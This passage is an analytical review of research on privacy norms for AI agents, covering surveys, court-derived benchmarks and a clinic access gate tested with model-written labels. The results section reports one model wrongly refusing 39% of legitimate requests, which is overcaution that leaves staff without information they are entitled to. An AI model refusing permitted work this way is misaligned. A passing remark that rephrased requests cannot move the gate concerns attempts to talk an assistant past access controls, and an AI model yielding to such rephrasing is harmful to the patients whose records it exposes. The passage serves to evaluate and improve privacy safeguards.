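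Respondents' average willingness to let a chatbot read their email in return for more personalized answers was 17 out of 100. Yet nearly half had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, so their survey responses may not predict what they would do with a useful assistant.

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how much of a private fact people would allow someone to share. From PrivacyLens, the benchmark of unfinished agent tasks, they took 60 scenarios that break a privacy norm. They wrote nine versions of the message for each, varying how much detail it gave and how clearly it identified the person. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about a domestic violence survivor's new habits. The least revealing version mentions only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing one names Emily, the park where she jogs and the support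 group she attends.

Each of the 169 participants judged about ten scenarios from the perspective of the sender, the recipient or the person concerned. Some were told that an AI assistant would send the message automatically. This did not significantly change overall acceptance, but it made people less willing to accept the sharing of names and other identifying details. People's norms for messages they write themselves may therefore be too loose for their agents.

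### Disagreement between respondents

*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents the same data as a test for language models, reports that participants accepted about half of all the versions. Acceptance fell from 74% for the vaguest anonymous version to 29% for the most detailed version with a name. The classification of the scenarios as violations in PrivacyLens may be correct, since most people rejected the full disclosure, but it is too coarse to determine what an agent may write.

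Participants also often disagreed with each other. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same role, with the same kind of sender (human or AI), agreed on an average of 59% of the nine versions, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. One person's answers in two different scenarios matched on only 64% of the versions, so a single privacy setting per person would not work well either.

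Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, found more agreement. They had 599 people read pairs of agents' messages and mark whether each message leaked sensitive information. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 78.4% of the time. To allow for chance, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For leaks, κ was 0.558, so annotators achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. This κ implies a pₑ of about 0.51.

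The choice of cases probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Tamber and colleagues kept only pairs of messages in which three language models all found a leak in at least one, which removes many borderline cases. Annotators could also revise their answers after reading an AI-written comparison of the messages. In a third survey, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 677 people rated how private various texts were, and the average agreement between pairs of raters was only 0.54.

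An assistant could instead learn each user's own boundaries. *CIDER* tests this by giving a model six scenarios with one person's answers, then asking it to predict that person's answers for a new scenario. The best of twelve models, GPT-5.4, was right 72% of the time. An assistant could collect more examples over time, but at this accuracy it is better suited to suggesting a setting than to applying one without asking.

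### What a majority can decide

Software needs one answer for each flow, so somebody has to choose a threshold. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues counted how often each respondent's answers differed from the rules each threshold produced, and found the fewest differences with thresholds between 40% and 60%. With stricter thresholds, the number levelled off at around 35 of each person's 88 or 89 answers. No threshold would suit everybody, and the researchers suggest leaving contested flows to individual preference.

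A popular rule can still be a bad one, so Nissenbaum also tests norms against ethical values and the purposes of the context. One problem is whose opinions are counted. The university survey asked students and recent graduates but not professors or registrars, who also have duties in these flows. If a company polled its whole staff on whether managers may learn the reason for an absence, healthy employees could outvote the few who want to keep an illness private.

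People's opinions can also adapt to the technology they use. Owners of smart-home devices rated most information flows slightly more favourably than non-owners, by up to 0.17 points. Owning a device may make people more tolerant, or tolerant people may be more likely to buy one. In the first case, a company that introduces an intrusive assistant and polls its users a year later may find that they approve.

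In *Developing the Administration's Approach to Consumer Privacy*, a comment to the US government, Shvartzshnaider argued that companies should discover their customers' norms and not merely dictate privacy controls. The comment adds that laws and handbooks may lag behind what most people expect. This is a good reason to survey people before choosing default settings. But the comment defines privacy as conformance with legitimate norms, and a survey can measure only whether people hold a norm, not whether it is legitimate.

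### Answers from court rulings

Courts give reasons for their decisions and have an authority that survey respondents lack. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) therefore builds a benchmark largely from court cases, along with privacy policies and official questionnaires. The possible answers are "permit", "prohibit" and "not applicable". The cases under HIPAA come from *GoldCoin* (2024), which found them in a public archive of court decisions. *GoldCoin* also generated artificial cases from the text of the law and had two legal experts review them.

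*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom et al., 2026) tested seven language-model configurations on 214 of these HIPAA flows. The models received the facts of each case but not the ruling or the relevant articles. The most accurate configuration, GPT-5.4-mini, matched 87.8% of the answers. But only 20 of the flows were prohibited, and GPT-5.4-mini labelled 11 of them as permitted. A program that never answered "prohibit" would miss all 20 and still be right about whether a flow was prohibited in 91% of cases. Overall accuracy therefore shows little about how well a model catches prohibited flows.

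Twenty cases are too few for a precise error rate, and a model that could look up the law might do better. Court cases are also an unusual sample, because people rarely sue over routine disclosures. A ruling on HIPAA also leaves many everyday questions unanswered. As Thornton and colleagues point out, the law may limit who can read a clinical record without specifying which nurse in a clinic may read a particular patient's record, so the clinic has to decide.

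### A gate that follows its labels

Privacy Conductor, the system that Thornton and colleagues built, is designed to enforce such local decisions. It sits between a clinic's AI assistant and its document store. A person, a group or a regulation, which the paper calls the policy authority, determines the labels in advance. The most important parts of a label are a sensitivity tier, such as "financial" or "clinical standard", and an access list of permitted roles, such as doctor or billing specialist. When someone asks the assistant a question, ordinary code checks each relevant document:

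1. The person must have an active role that is valid in the present setting. A doctor acting as an administrator does not count as a doctor.
2. The role must be on the document's access list.
3. If the document is about somebody and its tier requires it, the person asking must be assigned to that patient or employee.

The model receives only the documents that pass the gate. The result doesn't depend on the wording of the request, so no excuse or rephrasing can change it.

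To test the gate, the researchers invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible requests. The written policy permits 259 and denies 2,261, and the gate matched it on every request. This shows that the code works, but the match was almost guaranteed because the expected answers came from the same labels that the gate reads. The test is useful because it means any error in the next experiment must come from a label.

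In that experiment, language models labelled the documents and everything else stayed the same. The models saw each document's text, title, type and subject, along with a page of guidance on the tiers and roles. Each configuration labelled all 105 documents five times. The last column of this table counts decisions that varied over the five runs, and the other columns describe the first run:

| Configuration | Correct tier | Correct access list | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that changed |
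|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8 without extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were fairly good at assigning tiers, which describe what a document contains. For 19 of the 21 document types, the type alone determines the tier. Access lists were harder because they record the clinic's decisions, and nothing in a lab report shows whether the clinic lets nurses read it.

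An access list counted as wrong if it had even one role too many or too few, so the low percentages exaggerate the practical effect. Only 1.5% to 4.3% of all decisions were wrong, partly because an extra role matters only if someone in that role is also assigned to the patient. However, most requests in the test are easy to refuse. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 100 of the 259 legitimate ones (39%), which would make the assistant nearly useless to some staff.

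The changes between runs are in one way stronger evidence, because they do not depend on the researchers' labels being right. With Opus 4.8, the number of wrongly released documents ranged from 34 to 57, depending on which run the clinic kept. Some of this variation is ordinary randomness, since the Anthropic models ran at their default settings. But the OpenAI models also changed their answers, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever they could.

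A majority vote over the five runs barely helped Opus 4.8, which still had 33 wrong releases. With the vote, Sonnet 5 had 66, more than in any single run. Larger models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.4 matched far fewer access lists than its two smaller versions.

### Who should write the policy

Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the policy and that software outside the model should enforce it. The experiment supports this if the alternative is a model guessing the policy from the documents and a page of guidance, but it does not show that people would do better with the same guidance. Because one person wrote the reference labels, the researchers cannot separate model error from ordinary human disagreement, as they acknowledge. Judging by the surveys, a second person might well have written different access lists.

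A more detailed policy might also have helped the models. The guidance sends clinical records to clinical staff and financial records to billing staff, but an insurer's approval for a treatment contains both a diagnosis and billing codes. The models made most of their tier errors on such mixed records, and might have handled them correctly if the clinic had written a rule for them. People would still make the decision, but by writing rules instead of labelling every document.

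Mixed documents are a problem for human labellers too, because Privacy Conductor gives each document a single label. The clinic must either show the diagnosis to the billing specialist or withhold the codes the specialist needs. Separate labels for each field would solve this in a database but would require more labelling. They would be harder to apply to an email in which Ana mentions a late report and a hospital appointment in the same sentence.

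The work seems manageable in the invented clinic, whose policy uses only nine different access lists. But the clinic's 105 documents are tidy. A language model wrote them from prompts that included the intended labels, which may have made the models' task easier. A company's mailboxes and shared folders hold far more documents, many without a clear type, and new ones arrive every minute. Nobody will label them all by hand, so people will write rules for whole classes of document and use software to sort documents into them. Meta's governed annotations work roughly like this.

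Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the labels for documents that the rules do not settle, and a person could approve the parts that affect access. They have not tested this. The arrangement suits what models did well, but people who approve hundreds of drafts may stop reading them.

A reviewer who sees only the documents on which repeated runs disagree will miss the errors a model makes consistently. In this experiment, GPT-5.4's five runs agreed on the access list for 76% of the documents, but the first run was right for only 23%, so for at least 53% of the documents the model gave the same wrong list every time. A reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the labels on which the runs agree, and every label that would open a sensitive record to a new group.

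Even perfect access lists would not prevent the leaks in the two running examples. Ana is allowed to read Dr Cole's email and Omar is allowed to read his own settings file, so the gate would let the model read both. The gate controls what reaches the model but not what the model writes afterwards. To control that as well, the labels would also have to specify who may receive the information next, and the person with the authority to decide this may differ from case to case.

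Whoever runs the database can decide where its password may go, and hardly anyone will object. Ana's employer can decide, within the law, who sees the work calendar. But the employer has an interest in knowing about her illness, and being accountable for the policy does not make it a fair judge of whether it should be told. A company could use surveys to choose a cautious default, such as sharing the new date for a late report but not the reason for the delay, and let Ana allow more.
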